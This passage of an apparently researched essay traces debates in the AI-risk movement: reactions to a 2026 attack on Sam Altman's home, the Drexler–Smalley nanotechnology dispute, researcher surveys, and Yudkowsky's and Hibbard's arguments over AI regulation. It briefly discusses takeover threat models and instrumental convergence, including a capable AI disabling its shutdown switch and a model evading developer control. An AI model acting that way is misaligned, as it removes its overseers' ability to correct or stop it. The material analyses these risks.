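Within days, some officials and people in the industry blamed the wider movement, much as the LessWrong user had predicted. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the nation to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that when people put forward some of these ideas, "they do have consequences". Fortune published Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*, under a full headline that called the two organizations "anti-AI groups facing questions". PauseAI complained that a handful of commentators had used the attack to make the whole AI safety movement look extremist.

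But the accusation met resistance that it might not have met in 2012. By 2026 the heads of AI companies had themselves said that AI could cause mass destruction, as X users pointed out to Krishnan. It was hard to treat this belief as a mark of extremism when Altman, whose house had been attacked, had expressed a version of it himself. Hours after the attack, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", though he asked people to calm their rhetoric, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). He also implied that a critical magazine article had led to the attack, a suggestion that Mother Jones (2026) called unsubstantiated. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected publicly to lumping all critics of AI together as doomers, though he later said that Lehane's full remarks had given him a better impression.

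The old argument also rested on the assumption that ordinary people would recoil from an attack, but many people on social media cheered. Fortune (2026) quotes comments such as "Finally some good news on my feed". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes Instagram users, many of them under their full names, asking where they could contribute to bail. Duffy quotes an X user who compared the attacker to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing a health insurer's chief executive, and called both men "heroes". These commenters are not a representative sample of the public, so their comments can't show how common the approval was. The comments do suggest that applause might encourage the next attacker, a danger the LessWrong users had mostly overlooked.

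No published poll seems to have measured the attack's effect on opinion. Later polls show no general swing toward the industry. In August, Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* (2026) reported that support for building AI data centers had collapsed in every demographic group. In October, ABC News published *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). These polls are weak evidence against the fear, because people may dislike data centers for their noise or effect on electricity bills and still think that anyone who talks about extinction is a crank.

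Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that violence by a radical fringe can even make a movement's moderates more credible. He thought the movement against AI was gaining visibility and leverage despite criticism of its fringe. Presumably this happens only if the public can tell the moderates from the radicals, which gives peaceful groups a strong reason to condemn violence quickly and clearly.

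MIRI's president, Nate Soares, expected the opposite effect on politicians. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary of his post, he argued that killing for a cause makes leaders who support that cause feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. The AI researcher David Krueger denounced the attacks and said they would backfire. Another X user replied, as critics had in 2012, that thinking violence doesn't work is different from not wanting it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, is less open to this objection. Its *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible", which doesn't depend on whether such attacks work.

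At least one organization, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had already acted on the fear of guilt by association. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement, then parted ways with him little more than two weeks later. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced of a podcast on which Sherman called burning down the AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it learned of the danger.

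### Whether warnings make people violent

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against alarm about AI, read some of the suspect's Discord posts. NonZero Newsletter quotes her conclusion that he had gone through "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric". Transformer, which favors a broad public movement, grants that a young man who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone might see burning down a house as the lesser evil. Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. In an interview quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said he did not think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and he wanted a continuing effort to prevent this.

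PauseAI draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that frightened people look for something to do, and that protests and petitions give them a peaceful option. Without organized movements, it says, desperate individuals would still exist, but they would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Transformer adds that climate activists spent decades warning the public about an existential threat without provoking the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because responsibility for climate change is spread over millions of people and many decades. Warnings about AI often concern a handful of companies and a catastrophe that may be only years away, which gives a violent person specific targets and a reason to act soon.

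People also turn violent over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city council member who had backed a local data center. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. If the note explains the motive, staying quiet about extinction would not have protected him.

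Silence would also have achieved less in 2026 than in 2005. In 2005, the few people who worried about AI could perhaps have kept their fears from spreading. If PauseAI had gone silent in 2026, the warnings of Altman and other executives would still have circulated, and fewer people would have been telling their audience to stay peaceful.

The attack doesn't settle whether a peaceful outlet prevents violence. The suspect could have joined PauseAI's peaceful campaigns for two years but, by the group's account, joined none. That suggests an outlet isn't enough, but nobody can count the people who would have turned violent without one.

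An episode at Stop AI in November 2025 gives some support to each side. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a report that someone associated with Stop AI had threatened its employees. The group had found one of its members missing from his home and feared he might be a danger to himself or others. It alerted security staff at the major AI companies and publicly told him that, as far as it knew, he had not yet done anything he couldn't come back from. The group had failed to prevent a member from becoming a concern, but it noticed the problem and warned the people who might have been in danger.

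## The fear of losing the respect of scientists

A warning can also fail because experts find it silly, and the experts who mattered most here were AI researchers. They would probably have to help find any way to make AGI safe, and would certainly have to agree to use it. Some people worried about AI feared that researchers would first encounter the subject in an alarmist newspaper story, next to a picture of a red-eyed robot, and would dismiss it for good. A professor who has called AI risk nonsense in front of colleagues has a position to defend, which makes it harder for them to change their mind than for a newspaper reader.

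This argument assumes that safety work needs mainstream AI researchers. That was less obvious in 2001, when Yudkowsky hoped that a small team would build Friendly AI by itself. The argument also assumes that when a newspaper prints a silly story about an idea, scientists think less of the people who had the idea, and not just of the newspaper. The best evidence that they do comes from Eric Drexler's career.

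### Grey goo

Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers. It described "assemblers", machines small enough to build things by putting molecules in place. Assemblers might cure diseases and manufacture goods without pollution, but they might also copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his warning that artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler explained that he had included it because he feared readers would be too taken with the benefits to think about the risks.

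For years he struggled to win the respect of scientists, and by the late 1990s he seemed to be succeeding. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) called his Foresight Institute's November 1998 conference a raging success. The physicist Steven Chu, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before, gave the keynote, and some of the most prestigious chemists gave talks.

Then nanotechnology became both a government program and a public scare. In 2000 the United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate federal research, and Joy published his essay. The villain of Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) was a swarm of runaway nanomachines. In January 2003 ETC Group, which had campaigned against genetically modified crops, turned to nanotechnology. *The Big Down* (ETC Group, 2003) called for an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials.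 According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group also proposed shutting down all research on molecular manufacturing, Drexler's newer name for his idea of nanotechnology.

Prince Charles reportedly read the ETC Group's work, and grey goo reached the front pages. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) pointed out that only four of the 80 pages in the group's report discussed molecular manufacturing. Most of the rest covered topics such as jobs, monopolies and the health effects of tiny particles. Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (2004) reported that the prince later denied ever having used the expression "grey goo" or believed in the scenario. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) described scientists' nightmare that the public would reject nanotechnology as Britain had rejected genetically modified crops.

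### Drexler and Smalley

One of the worried scientists was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 and spent a decade promoting a national nanotechnology research program. He thought molecular assemblers were impossible and that talk of their dangers threatened public support for everyone else's work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which Smalley and Drexler argued about assemblers.

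Smalley had claimed in 2001 that a machine placing single atoms would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, do precise chemistry without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and so cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked Drexler to describe any chemistry he knew of that was as precise as an enzyme's but needed no water.

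Drexler then compared his machines to a factory. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction anyway. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of workable reactions was more than "a very, very short list".

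The letters didn't settle whether assemblers were possible. The New Atlantis (2004) said that the two were talking past each other and that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. But Drexler had only calculations and had not built an assembler, so a chemist could reasonably doubt the idea without having to prove it impossible.

In his last letter, Smalley turned from chemistry to children's fears about nanotechnology. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students and read 30 of their essays on the subject. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to join him in reassuring the children.

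In an earlier letter, however, Smalley had said that he was first drawn to nanotechnology in 1991 by reading *Engines of Creation*, the popular book that later embarrassed him.

### Where the money went

President George W. Bush signed the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) two days after the exchange appeared, so the exchange can't have influenced the law. The act authorized about $3.7 billion over four years for five federal agencies. It also required a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used to manufacture materials and devices. The study was not about Drexler's proposal, because molecules arrange themselves in self-assembly, whereas his machines would place them in chosen positions.

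Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes Mark Modzelewski, who spoke for an industry group, as saying that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the committee that carried out the study decided to look at more complex manufacturing systems anyway. It called for some basic experiments, but The New Atlantis later reported that federal money had gone to chemistry and materials science instead of those experiments or anything else of the kind Drexler proposed.

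Congress was more receptive to Drexler's warning than to his technology. The same act ordered a second study, on responsible development, which was to cover self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. It also told the program to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing AI "which exceeds human capacity". The scare had made Drexler unwelcome among chemists, but it still put his concerns, and one of Joy's, into federal law.

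### Publicity, evidence or money

Luke Muehlhauser, who had by then left MIRI for the large funder Open Philanthropy, drew a lesson from this for AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he looked at how new fields grow. He chose his cases partly for their similarity to AI risk research. Two of the fields, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, had grown especially slowly. Cryonics is the freezing of people who have just died, in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

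Muehlhauser found that the advocates of both had sought a mass audience before doing much technical work. They got plenty of media attention, which irritated scientists in neighboring fields who felt their own work deserved it more. Some scientists also wrongly suspected that the attention had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by speaking dismissively of those fields, and the scientists responded by keeping them out. By one cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, specialists in the biology of freezing changed their professional society's bylaws to block cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

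Muehlhauser was very unsure that any of this had slowed either field. Both may have grown slowly because their central claims were doubtful, which is a serious possibility for nanotechnology. Well before the scare, Garfinkel had criticized Drexler's ideas under the heading "Chemistry says it can't happen". Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found little consensus on whether this kind of manufacturing was feasible.

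Popular publicity alone did not ruin Drexler, since leading chemists came to his conference twelve years after his book. Technical doubts were also old by 2003, so they alone do not explain why scientists turned on him when they did. But a large federal program now existed, and fear of grey goo seemed to threaten it. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, blamed a coalition of researchers who wanted funding and feared that public concern would interfere with it. He was not a neutral witness, but Smalley had said much the same when he urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" stop the national program.

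Chemists were probably hostile to Drexler because of money, and they managed to exclude him because he had no working device. If he had shown them even a crude assembler, they would have found it much harder to leave him out. AI researchers in the 2000s were in a similar position. They had seen funding collapse after earlier waves of hype, and the people warning them about superhuman machines had nothing to show them.

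Muehlhauser's other cases show that the lesson is less general than it looks. Bioethics began with theologians and philosophers who annoyed many doctors, but it took over medical ethics within about two decades because courts and government commissions needed experts and doctors had neglected the subject. In Britain, Ruth Harrison's 1964 exposé of factory farming caused a public outcry that led to an official commission. Outsiders evidently don't need a profession's goodwill to get governments to restrain it. But the people worried about AI wanted researchers to solve a technical problem, and goodwill matters much more for that.

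### Fear of a fearful public

Arie Rip, a Dutch philosopher of science, thought the nanotechnologists had misread the public. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he studied the rules of thumb scientists use to predict how people will react to a new technology. He called them folk theories because they draw on some experience but nobody has checked them systematically.

One of these habits was to assume that the public goes from "wow" to "yuck", as it had supposedly done with genetic engineering. Rip objected that genetic engineering had critics from the start. He called another habit "nanophobia-phobia", an exaggerated fear among scientists that the public is afraid of nanotechnology. In *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, the physicist Richard Jones picked out Rip's most telling example, the widespread worry among insiders that a film of *Prey* would set off a major backlash.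 But according to *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), another summary of Rip's article, people who had read the novel tended to finish it more interested in nanotechnology and more positive about it. Rip had found something similar among chemists in 1982. They liked chemistry more than the public did, but they greatly overestimated how much the public disliked it.

Later surveys mostly support him. The National Nanotechnology Initiative summarized a poll in which tiny robots ranked as the lowest risk of nanotechnology. About one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers saw them as a risk at all. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) found that American nanoscientists were more worried than the public about some long-term effects on health and the environment. These polls came some years after the headlines of 2003, so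 they can't rule out a brief panic, but any panic had little lasting effect.

But Rip's diagnosis would not have comforted Drexler, because scientists who wrongly expect a backlash will still distance themselves from the person they think is provoking it. Someone warning about AI could likewise lose researchers' respect without frightening the public, if the researchers believed the public was frightened.

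Drexler still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. But he wished he had chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo" and had talked sooner about desktop factories with small rubber feet, which nobody would picture swarming across the countryside.

### Whether publicity had hurt Kurzweil

In the 2012 LessWrong thread *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, one user suggested that AGI might develop like nanotechnology, with "funding for molecule-sized robots that gets spent on chemistry instead", and wondered what AGI funding would be spent on instead. Another proposed narrow AI and machine learning. This was a hopeful idea for anyone afraid of AGI, but companies later used machine learning to build general systems.

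In the 2013 discussion of whether MIRI should write a short document for the public, one user warned that too much exposure can harm an idea and gave Ray Kurzweil as an example. The user thought Kurzweil had promoted the singularity so heavily that people had largely stopped taking him seriously, even though some of his ideas were solid. Another user asked whether the cause was his manner or his wrong predictions. If it was the predictions, a careful campaigner could avoid making bad ones and still address the public.

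A third user doubted that Kurzweil had lost any standing, pointing to his National Medal of Technology, a $500,000 prize for invention, a place in the National Inventors Hall of Fame, nineteen honorary doctorates, and more than 1,600 citations on Google Scholar for *The Singularity Is Near*. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Kurzweil received the medal, the prize and the Hall of Fame place between 1999 and 2002, largely for inventions such as reading machines for the blind, before the book came out in 2005. Scholars also cite books they disagree with. Better evidence is that Google, one of the companies most likely to build AGI, had hired him as a director of engineering in December 2012, though his reputation among academics may still have suffered.

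Someone in the same discussion who identified as an AGI researcher complained that many AGI researchers were paying attention to MIRI but remained unconvinced, because it had not given them a technical argument for its conclusions. On this view, MIRI's problem with scientists had little to do with publicity.

### AI researchers since 2014

Alarm about AI reached the newspapers in 2014, when Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race and Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Editors illustrated the stories with pictures of the Terminator. Many AI researchers were annoyed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

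But the scare did not end discussion of the subject. In January 2015, only weeks after Hawking's interview, many leading researchers signed an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. The letter, issued after a conference in Puerto Rico, did not mention extinction, so they could sign it without endorsing the headlines.

Surveys also suggest that the mockery was a poor guide to what researchers thought. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the AAAI. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come, and Etzioni concluded that experts did not see it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Katja Grace and colleagues asked about danger that year in a survey of researchers who had published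 at two leading machine learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines outperforming people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who had shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, publicly rejected such fears. The worriers of 2005 had imagined eminent scientists scorning alarmist press coverage, but by 2023 some of the most eminent were raising the alarm themselves.

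Grace and colleagues repeated their survey late in 2023, and 2,778 researchers replied. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 48% in 2016. Yet the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and three years of rapid progress have followed, so these figures may be well off by now. Still, they suggest that the typical researcher had not become much more pessimistic since 2016, although more researchers wanted something done and well-known ones had become willing to say so.

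The best-known converts say the systems' performance was their main reason. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio has said that he knew the arguments for years but did not take them to heart until after ChatGPT appeared. Selman had given much the same explanation for the earlier softening among AI researchers. The arguments still contributed, because a better chatbot does not by itself show that AI could get out of control, and Bengio already knew a worked-out case for that when the systems surprised him.

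The authority of prominent scientists probably changed what people were willing to say more than what they believed. The Center for AI Safety said it wanted to publicize how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A junior researcher who shared the worry could now point to Hinton, although one who preferred to defer to LeCun could do that too.

If scientists were persuaded mainly by how well AI systems performed, a louder campaign in 2005 would probably have won over few of them, and its failure would not have stopped them from changing their minds later. Drexler's field, nanotechnology, never had an equivalent of ChatGPT, so chemists had no occasion to reconsider his claims.

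Many AI researchers still know little about the detailed arguments for catastrophic risk from AI. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, though this may be because people who find a subject unconvincing don't read about it.

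## The fear that regulation would enforce bad ideas and favour careless developers

Few legislators in 2001 could have known the detailed arguments about AI risk, and that year Yudkowsky gave the fullest early argument against asking them for help. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how to design an AI that would stay good for people, and then turned to policy. He marked the headings on regulation and relinquishment with minus signs, and the heading on his own institute's work with a plus sign.

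### From public alarm to a useless law

Yudkowsky thought that if many people came to disapprove of AI, the most likely cause would be a "technophobic panic reaction". Frightened people would picture an AI as a human enemy who wants to dominate and whom its makers must restrain. He called this the adversarial attitude and thought it led to bad engineering. He argued that humans crave power because evolution favored ancestors who did, but an AI need not share the craving. And if an AI did want to do harm, restraints would fail once it became smarter than the people who had built them. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote, so developers had to work on what the AI wants.

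A frightened legislature would ask for restraints. Yudkowsky had heard many proposals to make some feature of AI mandatory, and in every case the feature was supposed to be "unbreakable", "nontamperable" or something similar. The usual model was Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid the robots in his stories to harm a human. Yudkowsky thought that absolute rules give people a psychological lift, and that people would see a loophole in much of what he considered essential, such as an AI's ability to treat its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence that might be mistaken. A law written in this spirit could waste effort, and might even forbid the better design.

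Yudkowsky did not rule out that Congress could learn the theory, but he wanted to see that happen before anyone made plans that relied on it. He was equally doubtful about a review board of eminent scientists. He thought a board that understood the subject less well than the average researcher could still do some good, as long as it understood it better than the worst of the leading projects, which it could then correct. But the board would also cause chaos by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. Its value would therefore depend on how many projects were in the lead and how much they differed in competence. He bet that the smartest researchers would have the most advanced projects and would be the most likely to handle the problem well.

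The bet looks doubtful now, because money for computer chips has done at least as much as brilliance to decide which AI companies lead. Yudkowsky wrote that if funding mattered more than intelligence, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. He expected that applying such a theory would take less than a tenth of the programming effort spent on the rest of the AI. But nobody has yet produced a theory that would meet his standard.

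### What a court can check

Even if legislators chose the right theory, Yudkowsky saw no good way to enforce it. He compared the problem with the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology. One of these recommends that a self-copying device encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error scrambles the instructions. An inspector can check that fairly easily. An inspector could also check, with more trouble, whether an AI project had used some of the structures Yudkowsky recommended. But nobody could verify that the programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their values to the machine.

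Yudkowsky drew an analogy with ordinary programming, where good programmers write modular code, meaning code in self-contained parts that they can change separately. A law could require this, but a programmer who did not understand the idea would only produce code that "looks modular, but probably isn't". Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could write a law on AI that would guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed and also let a court objectively verify that it had been obeyed.

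Yudkowsky's demand for a guarantee is a strict standard for a law. People keep building codes because fewer buildings fall down with them, even though the codes don't guarantee that a building will stand. Similarly, a rule that cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15% would fail his test but be well worth having. His case against such a rule depends on his other claim, that the rules would do active harm by entrenching a bad theory and bringing political influence into what should be a free contest of ideas.

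### Joy's "we"

Bill Joy had written that "we" must give up the dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity lacks the unity the word "we" implies. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily end world hunger. He wanted to see a test case before believing that anyone could turn the whole planet away from faster computers. His example was the worldwide abandonment of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

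Yudkowsky thought the most that advocates could achieve was a ban in the United States and most other countries. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, and AI would come within reach of the countries that had not joined, then of small factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually somebody might create it by accident. The ban would also drive the remaining research out of public view, and the most advanced project at any given time would be more likely to belong to "a fringe group, rogue state" or some other faction that cared less about safety. He thought a strong enough stigma could have the same effect without a ban, presumably because conscientious researchers would be the first to leave a field that everyone considered irresponsible.

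He accepted that public hostility can limit some technologies. A backlash might keep human cloning rare, expensive and secretive, which its opponents could count as a success. But he thought that building AI even once, anywhere, could change everything, so a policy that only made AI rare would have failed.

Yudkowsky thought people kept proposing relinquishment because the human mind recoils from any risk it has to accept. In his example, people might prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of ending up with a 90% risk of extinction to a plan with a definite 20% risk. The first plan carries a total risk of 85.5%, more than four times as high. But he made up the numbers, and someone who thinks that developing AI carries a 90% risk could use the same reasoning to support a ban.

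He thought a campaign could do damage even if it never changed a law. If the public came to think of AI as evil, Friendly AI would be "tarred with the same brush", and researchers and companies would become harder to persuade. A group that stuck to realistic dangers and avoided treating AI as a humanlike villain would do little harm beyond diverting some money. He thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a group would exist, but several later did, including his own institute.

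### Informal pressure and selective support

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to put pressure on each other instead of being regulated. They could use lists of design features, test problems and measures of performance, as long as they stayed free to judge how well a project was doing. He also objected to regulation on ethical grounds. He wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as a principle as soon as a second person says the same thing.

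Yudkowsky proposed selective support, which means speeding up the technology you want to arrive first. He argued that a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough votes, whereas each new donor or researcher can help a project a little. He wanted Friendly AI to come before advanced nanotechnology because a good AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, and he didn't see how nanotechnology would help comparably with AI. Readers who agreed could support the Singularity Institute, which published the argument and stood to benefit from it. That is a reason to read the argument carefully, but not to think it false.

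Selective support works best if the favored project has a real chance of reaching AGI first, or if the leading projects copy its methods. Otherwise, it slightly speeds up one careful project without affecting the careless ones.

### A challenge to name one regulation

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Singularity Institute had made a fundamental mistake by neglecting politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He predicted that the corporations and governments that owned these computers would make the AIs pursue profit or military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force these organizations to build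 AI that served everyone.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hibbard's politics depended on "an extremely different model of AI". He listed six assumptions behind it and rejected them all:

1. AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals.
2. An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same kind of AI.
3. Everyone's AI improves at roughly the same rate, with no sudden takeoff and no "first" AI.
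4. Giving an AI any morality you like is an easy problem.
5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
6. The choice of an AI's values creates conflicts of interest that are worth voting on.

Yudkowsky feared incompetent AI owners more than selfish ones. He described people who fought over an AI's values as "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because he expected anyone who tried to build an AI that served only their own company to fail to control it and die with everyone else.

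But regulation doesn't need all six assumptions. If it is hard to give an AI good values, for example, governments have more reason to stop people who don't know how. An official who can't judge an AI's morality from its design can still find out whether its owner has reported an accident.

Later that month, Yudkowsky asked for one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe outcome, which he said every supporter of regulation had so far failed to provide. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, but he proposed a rule. Any machine that learns and can perform more than a set number of operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only value. Experts would train it to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that the limit should be about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

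Hibbard also explained how to enforce the rule. Chips are everywhere, but few factories can make them, so governments could require manufacturers to include a mechanism that stops powerful chips from working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. Police could recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people and some of them will fall out. Treaties could set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The strict version would let only a government project build powerful learning machines, while a milder one would also license private projects that accepted inspectors on their design teams.

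The first half of Hibbard's proposal is a good example of what Yudkowsky feared, because if Congress had passed it, the law would have made a bad theory compulsory. Human happiness is an appealing goal, but Yudkowsky objected that a machine that learned to recognize it from smiles might fill the world with pictures of smiling faces.

The second half has held up much better. Hibbard correctly expected advanced AI to appear first in huge, conspicuous facilities owned by wealthy organizations, and since 2022 the United States has used its control over the chip supply to restrict exports of advanced AI chips. His numerical limit has held up less well, because a single top-end AI chip can now perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the limit would cover a machine that fits on a desk.

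### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky (2008) made the case in a more general form in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. One group with enough determination, talent and money can carry out a local strategy by itself. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature, a country's electorate or the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single person or small group can ruin it. Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies unworkable. He classed speeding up a good technology as local and slowing a bad one as majoritarian, while stopping a bad one would usually require unanimity.

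People cannot simply choose the strategy they like best, because the nature of AI determines which strategies could work. The chapter gives two conditions for each case.

| Strategy | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. | A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a minority of unfriendly ones. |
| Local, easy version | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. | One Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones. |
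| Local, hard version | The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly. | If that AI is Friendly, it can stop hostile AIs or find another way to keep people safe. |
| Unanimous | One AI can wipe out humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs. | No AI is powerful enough to stop people from building one AI after another. |

The unanimous case is hopeless, Yudkowsky wrote, since anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs.

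He thought the hard local case was the most likely because he expected a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold. An AI might start to improve itself and become superintelligent within weeks, before any other project got close. Or two AIs might stay almost equal until one invented nanotechnology six hours before the other and used it to shut its rival down. Persuading most people to build safe AI would not help if one exception could kill everyone. But a single successful project could protect everyone, so somebody had to solve the technical problem only once, though it was extremely hard.

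Yudkowsky also had practical objections to a majoritarian strategy. He thought raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, was vastly easier than achieving global political change. Majoritarian strategies, he argued, take decades, depend on luck, and fail far more often than history books suggest, because historians write about the movements that had an effect. He warned that one life would not be enough, and advised people not to bother unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to the effort.

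He admitted that he might be wrong about sudden jumps in intelligence, but argued that planning for them was safer because an AI design that stayed Friendly through a rapid takeoff would probably stay Friendly through a slow one. If no jump came, people could switch to trying to make most AIs Friendly.

This works for the design of an AI but is much less convincing for politics. By Yudkowsky's own account, a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so people who wait for proof of a slow takeoff before they start a movement will probably start too late. The natural hedge would have been for some people to do research while others began building a movement. Someone who rejects that plan has to believe that the movement would harm the research.

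Up to the end of 2026, AI has developed more as the majoritarian strategy requires. Several companies have stayed close together for years, each releasing a series of gradually better systems. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a comparison of opinions on AI risk, reports that Yann LeCun expects this to continue. He thinks superintelligence will come gradually, so developers can add guardrails at each step, and that people could use good AIs against any that went rogue. These expectations nearly match the chapter's two conditions for a majoritarian strategy. A gradual takeoff would make regulation more workable but, in his view, less urgent, because he also concludes that people overstate the danger. The record so far can't settle whether he is right, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which is how Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump to begin.

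### The laws that legislatures passed

Three American state laws now provide a partial test of Yudkowsky's prediction. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three concern developers of the most powerful AI systems, and in California and New York the main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

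These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California protects employees who report dangers. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year.

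No state has required companies to build Asimov's laws into their AIs. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, which is close to what worried Yudkowsky and has little to do with robots resenting humans. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closest to requiring one of his "unbreakable" features. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely. A shutdown switch is sensible, but the theory of instrumental convergence predicts that a sufficiently capable AI would try to disable it. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then sought advice from a group of academics, roughly the committee of distinguished scientists that Yudkowsky had dreaded. The group's 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, but did not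 endorse any theory of how to make an AI safe.

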